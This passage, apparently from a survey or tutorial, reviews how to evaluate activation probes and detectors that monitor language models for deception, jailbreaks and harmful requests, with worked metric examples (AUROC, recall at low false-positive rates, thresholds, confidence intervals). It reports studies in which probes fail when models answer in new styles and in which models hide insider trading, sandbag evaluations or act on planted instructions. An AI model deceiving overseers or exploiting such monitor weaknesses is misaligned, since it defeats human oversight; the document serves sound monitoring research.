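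*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on replies written in new styles. Kumar trained the probes on four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to separate answers given under an honest system prompt from answers given under a deceptive one. On ordinary held-out answers, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model. Kumar then had the models reply in eight new styles, such as pirate talk, slang and academic prose, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. From the smallest model to the largest, the average AUROC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, the last of which is no better than chance. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learned.

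Adding answers in four of the styles to the training data seemed to solve the problem. On the four styles still held out, the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data. But the second experiment also used a different layer of the largest model, and its results include a probe trained at that layer without any of the styled answers.

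| Probe on the largest model | Layer | Average AUROC on the same four unseen styles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without styles | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained without styles | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained with four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer, and the styled training data added 0.062. Probes at both layers score almost perfectly on plain answers, so plain validation data could not have shown that one layer was much safer than the other. Even without styled training data, the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model also did better in the second experiment, averaging 0.92 on these four styles instead of 0.78.

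The probes' robust scores in this study may not mean that they detect deception robustly. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were probably correct, because the model had ignored the instruction to lie. The probes did just as well on these as on real falsehoods. As Kumar notes, the probes may be detecting the instruction to lie, and more varied training may only have made them better at that.

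### Role-play and spurious correlations

Von Klinski and colleagues designed their tests to separate falsehood from cues like the instruction. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions once as a normal assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered falsely.

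In these data the system prompt alone reveals the label, since only the characters say false things. The researchers built a second version with matched pairs, in which the true and false answers follow the same character prompt. They also made three sets in which a suspected cue predicts the wrong label. In one, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replies either "(13)" or "[11]". In another, the false answer is the more probable one, and in the third, it matches what a character privately believes.

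The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for the paper's new probe and five of the earlier probes tested alongside it. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
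| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All six probes look usable on the first test. On the matched pairs, two of them give reversed results. All five earlier probes in the table fail badly on the format test, which suggests that they partly detect whether the model is following its instructions. Even the probe trained on matched replies has this problem, because the honest and dishonest replies in its training data could still differ in how well they followed instructions.

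The new probe's training data include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so obeying the prompt no longer predicts telling the truth. This makes its perfect score on the format test expected. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the training data included no such characters. There are probably more cues to find, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but only 0.171 on the matched pairs.

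Whether the low scores count as failures depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when the user asked the model to play a part. They defend this on safety grounds, since the user sees the same false content either way. Natarajan and colleagues want a deception detector to ignore harmless role-play. A speech the model gives as a flat-earther is a positive in the first study and would be a hard negative in the second, so an evaluator has to decide how to label such role-play before choosing a test set.

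### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues examined whether one probe can detect different types of deception. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B using pairs of system prompts, one honest and one dishonest, placed before the same factual statement. Some pairs described a specific type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the wording of the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer and the set of facts each accounted for less than 3%.

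On ten deception datasets, the standard prompt pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on 50 examples from each of three datasets, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from the MASK honesty benchmark, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The last comparison is unfair to the single probe. The researchers picked each specialised probe by its score on the same data they used for the reported results, and they call the result a post-hoc oracle. Some of the specialised probes' advantage must be luck, because they took the highest of many noisy scores.

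Two further checks suggest the gain isn't all luck. The researchers split each dataset in half at random and picked the best of 16 specialised probes on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also had a language model write a new dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. The probe meant for each type beat the standard probe in 12 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching probes to threats seems to help somewhat, though a company shouldn't count on the full 0.108 gain.

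In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe that fails on a new dataset lacked the necessary information. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They represented the activations by their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most.

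The table shows the two datasets where there was most room to improve. On the third, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874.

| Probe | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
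| Trained on the target dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

For the third row, a search added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled target examples. It stopped at about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging. The weights came from role-play alone, so the role-play data contained nearly everything needed to detect the other deceptions. The ordinary probe had put its weight on components that don't generalize to them. An evaluator facing a new source has no target labels, so these scores are an upper bound on what better selection could achieve.

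The 19 components in the second row needed no target labels. A language model looked at the role-play texts with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. All these results come from one model and one source dataset, and Yoo and Skapars took their layer from earlier work in which it had the best AUROC across domains, so the choice of layer depended on how well probes transfer.

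### Narrow training data or several representations

A probe might fail on data unlike its training data because the training data were too uniform and it learned a cue that happened to accompany the concept. More varied training data should fix this. A probe might also fail because the model has no single representation of the concept, in which case an evaluator would need examples of every variety of the concept that matters.

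A small example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose stating a falsehood moves the activations along a direction u₁, and concealing a fact moves them along u₂, at right angles to u₁. A probe trained only on falsehoods learns w = u₁. Concealment leaves w · x unchanged, so the probe's AUROC on concealment is 0.5. A probe trained on both can learn w = u₁ + u₂ and detect both, so more varied training data fixes the probe even though falsehood and concealment have separate representations.

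A more informative test is to train on all but one variety of the concept and test on the one left out. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* did this with five types of reasoning error, and the probes still flagged the type left out of training. We would expect this if the types share a representation.

The evidence on deception is mixed. Kumar tested probes across three datasets: answers under honest and deceptive instructions, role-play, and questions from MASK. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on MASK. Retraining probes at the layer best suited to the target dataset did not help on average. Kumar takes this as evidence that different kinds of deception occupy separate regions of activation space.

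But separate representations would give a probe a score near 0.5, as in the example with u₁ and u₂. A score of 0.147 means that something the probe relies on is present in both datasets but is associated with the opposite label in the second. This could be an accidental cue, such as obedience to instructions. The two datasets may also not test the same concept, because one is labeled by the instruction and the other by whether a statement contradicts the model's belief.

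*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that both explanations hold, with some directions in a model tracking truth across many domains and others in only one. This would explain why some probes transfer broadly and others hardly at all. The paper also reports that the similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how activations vary, predicts almost exactly how well one probe will do on the other's domain. This similarity helps explain failures, but measuring it requires a probe for the new domain, and therefore labelled examples from it. According to the paper, new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

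I think narrow training data explain a good part of the failures reported so far. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed much of the problem mainly by adding examples that broke the link between truth and obedience, and Yoo and Skapars found that role-play data already contained most of what was needed. Neither result rules out that models represent a concept in several ways. Without settling that question, an evaluator can report the score for each left-out variety separately, since an average could hide one that the probe misses completely.

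### When positives are too few to hold out

All of this requires enough positives to divide among training, validation and test sets. A company that has confirmed five cases of sabotage by its own model can't spare many for validation and testing, although it has plenty of harmless transcripts. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this situation with the spam emails and MASK answers described earlier. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positives and either the same number of negatives or all the negatives they had (1,750 for spam and 340 for MASK).

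Using all the negatives was better on average. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. It also raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate (the share of positives caught when the threshold flags 1% of negatives) by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on MASK. The gain in AUROC almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives. The benefit was also unreliable on a new source, spam text messages, where using all the negatives with 1 to 10 positives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 percentage points.

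Tyagi and Heimersheim held out no validation set for their main results and fixed the layer and the regularisation in advance. This is sensible when positives are scarce, because trying many settings on three examples would mostly pick out those that did well by chance. However, their test sets contained many more positives than an evaluator with so few would have, and they picked the five best probes by their results, which someone with only ten positives couldn't have identified.

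An evaluator with few positive examples can train on all but one of them, score the one left out against held-out negatives, and repeat this for each positive. This still measures the false-positive rate well, since negatives are plentiful, but it leaves recall uncertain. If a detector catches ten out of ten unseen positives, its true recall could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

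Synthetic examples are a tempting way to make up for a shortage of real positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini the few real spam emails and asked it for new ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives with synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling the number of positives worked best.

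Average performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number of emails, and it fell most when there were very few real emails to start from. The researchers suggest that the probes had begun to fit the generator's style. Their software rejected exact duplicates, but they read the generated emails and found that some were still very similar. But SAE probes kept improving even at twenty times the original number, while probes that compare a text with the average positive example got much worse, perhaps because many similar emails pull that average away from real spam.

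Synthetic positives belong only in the training data. They are variants of the real examples given to the generator, so the same rule applies to them as to templates. When an evaluator holds out a real positive for testing, the training data can't include any synthetic example made from it. In practice, this means generating a new batch for each round from only the remaining positives.

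## Choosing and reading the metrics

A detector scores every example in the test set, and the evaluator has to summarise thousands of scores in a few numbers. Some metrics measure how well the scores rank the examples, while others count the errors at one threshold. A detector can rank examples well and still make too many errors at its threshold to be useful for raising alerts.

### Counting errors at one threshold

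Suppose a toxicity detector runs on 1,000 messages, of which 100 are toxic. It flags 80 of the toxic messages and 45 of the harmless ones, giving 80 true positives (TP), 45 false positives (FP), 20 false negatives (FN) and 855 true negatives (TN).

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | How often is the detector right on this mix of messages? | 93.5% |
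| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of toxic messages does it catch? | 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of harmless messages does it flag? | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | How often would it be right if both classes were equally common? | 87.5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of its alarms are real? | 64% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Are precision and recall both high? | 71% |

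A detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90% on these messages, but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. However, balanced accuracy treats wrongly flagging 1% of the negatives as just as bad as missing 1% of the positives, which is rarely what a company wants if negatives are a thousand times more common. F1 ignores true negatives.

All six numbers change with the threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on cases that either comply with or violate written regulations. Qwen3Guard, a model fine-tuned to screen for unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.158 at its built-in threshold and 0.804 after the researchers reset the threshold using a small set of labelled examples, although its ranking of the cases did not change. Anyone who saw only the first F1 would conclude that Qwen3Guard can hardly detect violations.

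### Ranking and calibration

AUROC measures the ranking without using a threshold. For a random positive with score S⁺ and a random negative with score S⁻,

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

The second term matters for LLM judges that give whole-number scores, because many of their scores tie. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78, and it would stay the same if every score were halved.

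The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes what share of alarms are correct as the threshold drops far enough to catch every positive. Evaluators often compute it by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each positive. In the example, the precision is 1 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, for an average of 0.81. If there were ten negatives at each of the three negative scores, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but the average precision would drop to 0.47. A detector that guesses at random gets an average precision close to the share of positives, so 0.5 is about chance level on a balanced test set but impressive when one example in a hundred is positive. Evaluators can therefore compare this metric only between detectors tested on the same mix of positives and negatives.

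A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual share of positives, so that about 80% of the texts that score 0.8 are positives. To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts examples into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of positives, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. Sadhu and colleagues report that this average gap was 0.023 for their activation-based score on the domain that supplied its labelled examples and 0.156 on other domains.

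Even a perfectly calibrated probe becomes miscalibrated when positives become rarer. If it was trained on equal numbers of both classes, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Where only one text in 100 is positive, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This matters to someone who reads the score as a probability, but not to someone who only uses it to trigger an alarm at a fixed threshold. (Many papers also use "calibration" for the choice of threshold, which is a separate matter.)

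### What an AUROC implies about recall

A monitor that runs on ordinary traffic can usually afford few false alarms, so its recall at a low FPR matters more than its AUROC. A simple model connects the two. Suppose the scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of positives a normal distribution with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

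AUROC = Φ(d / √2), so d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The threshold that flags 1% of negatives lies at 2.326, and a positive exceeds it with probability

recall at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.326).

For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and d is 2.326. The average positive then lies at the threshold, so the detector misses half of the positives.

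| AUROC | d | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Small differences near the top of the AUROC scale can therefore correspond to large differences in recall at a low FPR. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. Under these assumptions, that gap would be a lead of about ten points in recall at 1% FPR.

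Measured recall can be much lower than the normal model predicts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts. In one family, the attacks end in an optimised string of characters. On these attacks with Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR of 5.4%. The normal model predicts a recall of 73% from those figures, but its measured recall was 11.4%. With Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the FPR 3.2%, which gives a predicted recall of 55%, and the measured recall was 0.2%.

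The attacks in this family all make the same request, and on Llama-2 most of them scored just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to flag 11 more of the 500 harmless prompts, for a total of 7.6%, raised recall from 11.4% to 100%. A cluster like this barely lowers AUROC, which weights every pair of a positive and a negative equally, because nearly all the negatives score lower than the cluster. Recall at a low FPR depends entirely on how the positives compare with the few highest-scoring negatives.

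*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) found a similar gap when probing for misleading reports by agents doing everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The detector had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the misleading runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

A detector with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the threshold where it will be used. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse a request, then retrained it to rank well only where the FPR is below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow a 10% FPR, recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at a 5% FPR made recall worse.

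AUROC is still useful for comparing scores that have no common scale. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses it as the main metric, partly because no single threshold suits both logistic regression and mean-difference probes. AUROC is also a reasonable choice early on, before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable.

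### Rare concepts and long transcripts

A low FPR can still produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of positives in the traffic, r the recall and f the FPR, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The table applies a detector with 95% recall and a 1% FPR to a million conversations.

| Share of positives | Positives caught | Negatives flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
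| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Most test sets resemble the first row, while most monitoring resembles the third. For half the alarms in the third row to be real, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%. A precision of 0.9% may still be good enough for a first filter, because a slower, more careful detector then checks about 10,000 conversations instead of a million. It would be far too low for a system that blocks users automatically.

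Long transcripts make false alarms more common, because a monitor that scores every step of an agent's work has many chances to be wrong. If each harmless step has a probability p of triggering an alarm, and errors are independent, a harmless transcript with n steps triggers at least one alarm with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a classifier with a false alarm rate of p = 1% per step will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of transcripts with n = 100 steps. Reducing that to 1% of transcripts would require an error rate of about one step in 10,000. Errors in a real transcript are rarely independent, since a subject that sets off one false alarm often sets off more. That concentrates the false alarms in fewer transcripts, but the error rate per step isn't enough to calculate how many fewer. Gao points out that without assuming independence, the rate per transcript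 could be anywhere from p to np, capped at 100%.

The evaluator can measure the false alarm rate per transcript directly by taking the highest score in each harmless transcript and setting the threshold on those maxima. Gao did this for an agent that read tool results containing planted instructions, where the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. Each test case was ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases. At that threshold, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. Ten attempts per case is a demanding test, and Gao warns that the result doesn't describe a system that runs each task once.

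The same problem affects probes that pool tokens by taking a maximum, because a longer text has more tokens that might score high. One such probe tested by Kramár and colleagues flagged 1.12% of harmless short prompts and, at the same threshold, 82.14% of harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with mean pooling flagged only 0.5% of those long prompts, but it missed 99.13% of the long attacks.

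### Where the threshold comes from

A false-positive rate depends on the detector, the threshold and the set of negatives, so "recall at 1% FPR" can support quite different claims. If the evaluator chooses the threshold using the test negatives, the result shows that a threshold with this trade-off exists, but a developer could not have known it before deployment. If the threshold is fixed using separate validation data, the result shows what a developer could have achieved, and the FPR on the test set is also a result, since it may differ from 1%. If the threshold is set using unrelated traffic, such as everyday chat, the result shows how much the detector catches when ordinary users rarely trigger it, but gives little information about how often it flags harmless texts that resemble positives.

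Tehabsim and colleagues measured what happens when the traffic changes. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real users. The table shows the results for a linear probe, with recall averaged over the twelve families of jailbreaks.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, 5% threshold set on ToxicChat | Recall, 1% threshold set on ToxicChat |
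| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The probe reached 95.4% recall with a threshold that also flagged almost one in five harmless user messages. Because only 200 prompts were used to set the threshold, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but all four results are above that. The probable cause is that Dolly prompts scored lower than real messages, perhaps because the probe's negative training examples included other Dolly prompts.

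Text-based detectors have the same weakness. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a text-similarity detector's threshold so that it flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the detector flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

A classifier's ranking sometimes transfers to a new domain better than its threshold does. Sadhu and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% FPR in one regulatory domain and applied it in others. The 95th-percentile FPR across pairs of domains was 26% to 31%, depending on the setup. They recommend keeping the direction but setting a new threshold for each domain.

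A new threshold can't help if the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap too much. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests that had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the kind of data they were trained on. On 70 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless twin, the AUROCs were between 0.701 and 0.860. At the original thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless twins. Choosing new thresholds from other matched pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329. Yet the same probes flagged few prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A low FPR on one set of hard negatives therefore doesn't guarantee the same on another.

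Thresholds sometimes transfer to new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set a threshold on data like their probe's training data, and it gave 94% recall and a 3% false positive rate on denials of a hidden goal.

### A probe with 95 to 99% recall

In the widely cited *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained logistic regression probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B. One training set used pairs of prompts with the same true statement, cut off a few words before the end, after a system prompt that told the model to be honest in one case and deceptive in the other. Another used simple role-plays. The tests included more realistic deception, such as a model hiding insider trading from its managers or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

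The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. It caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of responses in chat data unrelated to deception.

These two results use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive reports on insider trading with honest ones, while the recall figure uses a threshold based on ordinary chat. Suppose every honest report about trading scores higher than almost all ordinary chat and lower than every deceptive report. The AUROC and recall would both be perfect, but the classifier would flag every honest report. The choice of negatives can also affect which method looks best. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary of the study, logistic regression was the best method for telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, but the methods were about equally good at telling deceptive responses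 from honest ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes are promising for future monitoring but do not currently perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception.

Cooney and colleagues later replicated the study and found a mistake in the published code that set the threshold. The code took the 99th percentile over the pooled token scores of all harmless responses, when it should have used one score per response. They report that correcting this lowered recall at 1% FPR from at least 96% to 73.2%. Pooling tokens can make the threshold too low because long responses supply most of the tokens. For example, 3% of harmless responses might be short and score high, but contain only 0.3% of the tokens. The 99th percentile over tokens can then lie below all of their scores, in which case the threshold flags at least 3% of harmless responses instead of the intended 1%.

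*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on role-plays and got an AUROC of 0.963 and 86.7% recall at 1% FPR. It describes this as matching the original results, although 86.7% is below the 95 to 99% that the original paper is known for. The AUROC has replicated better than the recall, as expected, since it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

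### How many negatives a low FPR needs

With 100 negatives, the threshold for a 1% FPR depends on the one or two that score highest, so a different sample could change it a lot. Bajwa and Poesio therefore don't report recall at 1% FPR for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, but even 100 is very few. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 negatives, the 95% interval for its FPR runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and it narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2% if the detector flags 100 of 10,000.

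Someone who needs assurance that the FPR is below a limit α can calculate the minimum. If the true FPR were α, the probability of no false alarms among m independent negatives would be (1 − α)ᵐ. For this to be at most 5%,

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

| FPR limit | Fewest negatives for 95% confidence | Negatives for about 10 false alarms | Negatives for about 100 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
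| 5% | 59 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

With only the minimum number of negatives, the threshold has to be at or above the highest-scoring one, which can lower recall. Gao had 69 negatives for setting a threshold on the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' study, so certifying a 5% FPR limit meant using the highest negative score. On the test set, the combined text and activation detector then had an FPR of only 0.7% and a recall of 64%. Recall at a true 5% FPR was probably higher, but 69 negatives were too few to find that threshold safely. In a test on web agents, Gao had 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% limit, and set no threshold. The detector therefore raised no false alarms, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

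The word "independent" is important in these calculations. Suppose a test set has 200 conversations of 500 tokens each. Treating the 100,000 tokens as separate examples would suggest enormous precision. But if the scores of two tokens in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of tokens per conversation. With ρ = 0.2, the factor is about 101. The 100,000 tokens carry as much information as about 1,000 independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignores this is ten times too narrow.

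Resampling whole conversations avoids the problem. The evaluator draws 200 conversations at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the metric from all their tokens. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. If several conversations share a template or a task, the evaluator should draw whole groups instead, as Gao does by resampling tasks with all their attempts. When the threshold comes from validation data, the evaluator needs to resample those data too, because otherwise the interval leaves out the uncertainty about the threshold.

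### Averages over datasets

Researchers often average a metric over several datasets, which can hide a dataset on which the detector works backwards. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on nine datasets and 0.28 on the tenth has an average of 0.88. The 0.28 comes from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which trained one probe on statements that followed a prompt to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expected false statements, so the true ones counted as lies. The resulting probe mostly ranked ordinary true and false statements the wrong way round. Reversing the scores would fix the result on that dataset, but only someone with labels for it would know to do so.

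Average recall has the same problem. With Llama-3, MTK caught an average of 74.2% of attacks across the twelve families, but only 0.2% in one of them. In Kramár and colleagues' results, an ordinary attention-pooled probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks but had a weighted error of only 3.53%, because the weighting counts the false alarm rate on harmless traffic ten times as much as a miss rate. That weighting is sensible for a company with mostly harmless users, but it means that even total failure on one type of attack barely raises the weighted error.

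Averaging over random seeds can also hide failures. Tehabsim and colleagues reran MTK several times, changing the stored prompts it uses for comparison. With Mistral, recall on the attacks with optimised endings ranged from 0% to 100%, while the average AUROC over all families stayed fairly stable.

Averaging the AUROCs of the individual datasets is better than computing a single AUROC on the pooled data, because a detector can score well on pooled data by recognising which dataset a text came from. Suppose datasets A and B are the same size, and 90% of the texts in A are positive but only 10% of the texts in B are. A detector that scores every text in A above every text in B, and scores texts at random within each dataset, has an AUROC of 0.5 on each dataset but 0.90 on the pooled data.

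### A minimal report

The table gives a short report for a hypothetical toxicity detector tested on two online forums. The test data includes 200 toxic and 5,000 harmless conversations from each forum.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | One score per conversation |
| Test data | Two forums absent from the training data |
| AUROC | Forum A 0.98, forum B 0.94 |
| Source of the threshold | 99th percentile of 10,000 harmless validation conversations from other forums |
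| FPR on the test set | 1.5% (150 of 10,000), 95% interval 1.3–1.8% |
| Recall at that threshold | 60% (240 of 400), 95% interval 55–65% |
| Recall by dataset | Forum A 74%, forum B 46% |
| FPR on hard negatives | 9% of 500 harmless conversations that quote an insult |
| Precision if 1 conversation in 1,000 is toxic | 3.8% |
| Method for intervals | 2,000 resamples of whole conversations |

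## Word-level baselines and probe controls

A probe's AUROC of 0.95 is hard to interpret without the score of a much simpler classifier for comparison. If a classifier that only counts words scores 0.94, an evaluator has little reason to store activations, but if it scores 0.60, the task needs more than vocabulary. Simple baselines usually take minutes to train, and the comparison is fair only if they use the same training examples, test set and metric as the probe.

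### What each competitor rules out

| Competitor | Input | What it means if it scores as well as the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority class | None | The probe has learned nothing useful |
| Length and formatting | Counts of words, digits, line breaks and so on | The classes differ in form, and the test can't show more than that |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | Word counts | Vocabulary is enough on this test set |
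| Input embeddings | One fixed vector per token | The model's layers add nothing on this test set |
| Small fine-tuned text encoder | The full text, in order | The task may need context, but not this model's activations |

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows why even the accuracy of a majority-class baseline is worth reporting. Kazei trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Of the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B failed to answer correctly, it refused 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Always predicting a wrong answer is therefore right 73.2% of the time, and a probe with 75% accuracy would have learned very little.

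Another of Kazei's probes predicted whether a question concerned events after the end of the model's training data. It was right 98.2% of the time, but classifiers using only the text reached 94.0% to 95.2%, and nearly all the questions about later events name a year. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the model represents the limits of its own knowledge.

A small text encoder such as BERT has learned general patterns of language by filling in missing words. The evaluator trains it further on the same labelled examples as the probe. It is a much stronger baseline than word counts because it can use word order and context. With only a few dozen labels, however, it may overfit and make the probe look better than it is.

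### How TF-IDF scores a sentence

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a measure of how rare the word is. For a word t in a text d,

tfidf(t, d) = count(t, d) × ln(N / N_t),

where N is the number of training texts and N_t is the number that contain t. Logistic regression then combines these values as a linear probe combines activations, with one learned weight per word.

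Take the sentence "The soup was awful" again, with invented values from 1,000 training reviews and a constant of −1.

| Word | Reviews containing it | Rarity, ln(N / N_t) | Learned weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 900 | 0.11 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| soup | 50 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| was | 600 | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| awful | 20 | 3.91 | 0.6 | 2.35 |

The contributions add up to 2.75. Subtracting 1 gives 1.75, and σ(1.75) is 0.85, so the classifier labels the review negative. This example omits the rescaling that most software applies to each text's values to limit the effect of length.

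Changing the sentence to "The soup was not awful" makes it less negative, but can raise its score for negative sentiment. If "not" occurs in 300 reviews and has a weight of 0.3 because unhappy customers use it more often, it adds 0.36 to the score, bringing it to 0.89. Counting two-word phrases as well can fix this, but only if "not awful" occurs often enough in the training reviews.

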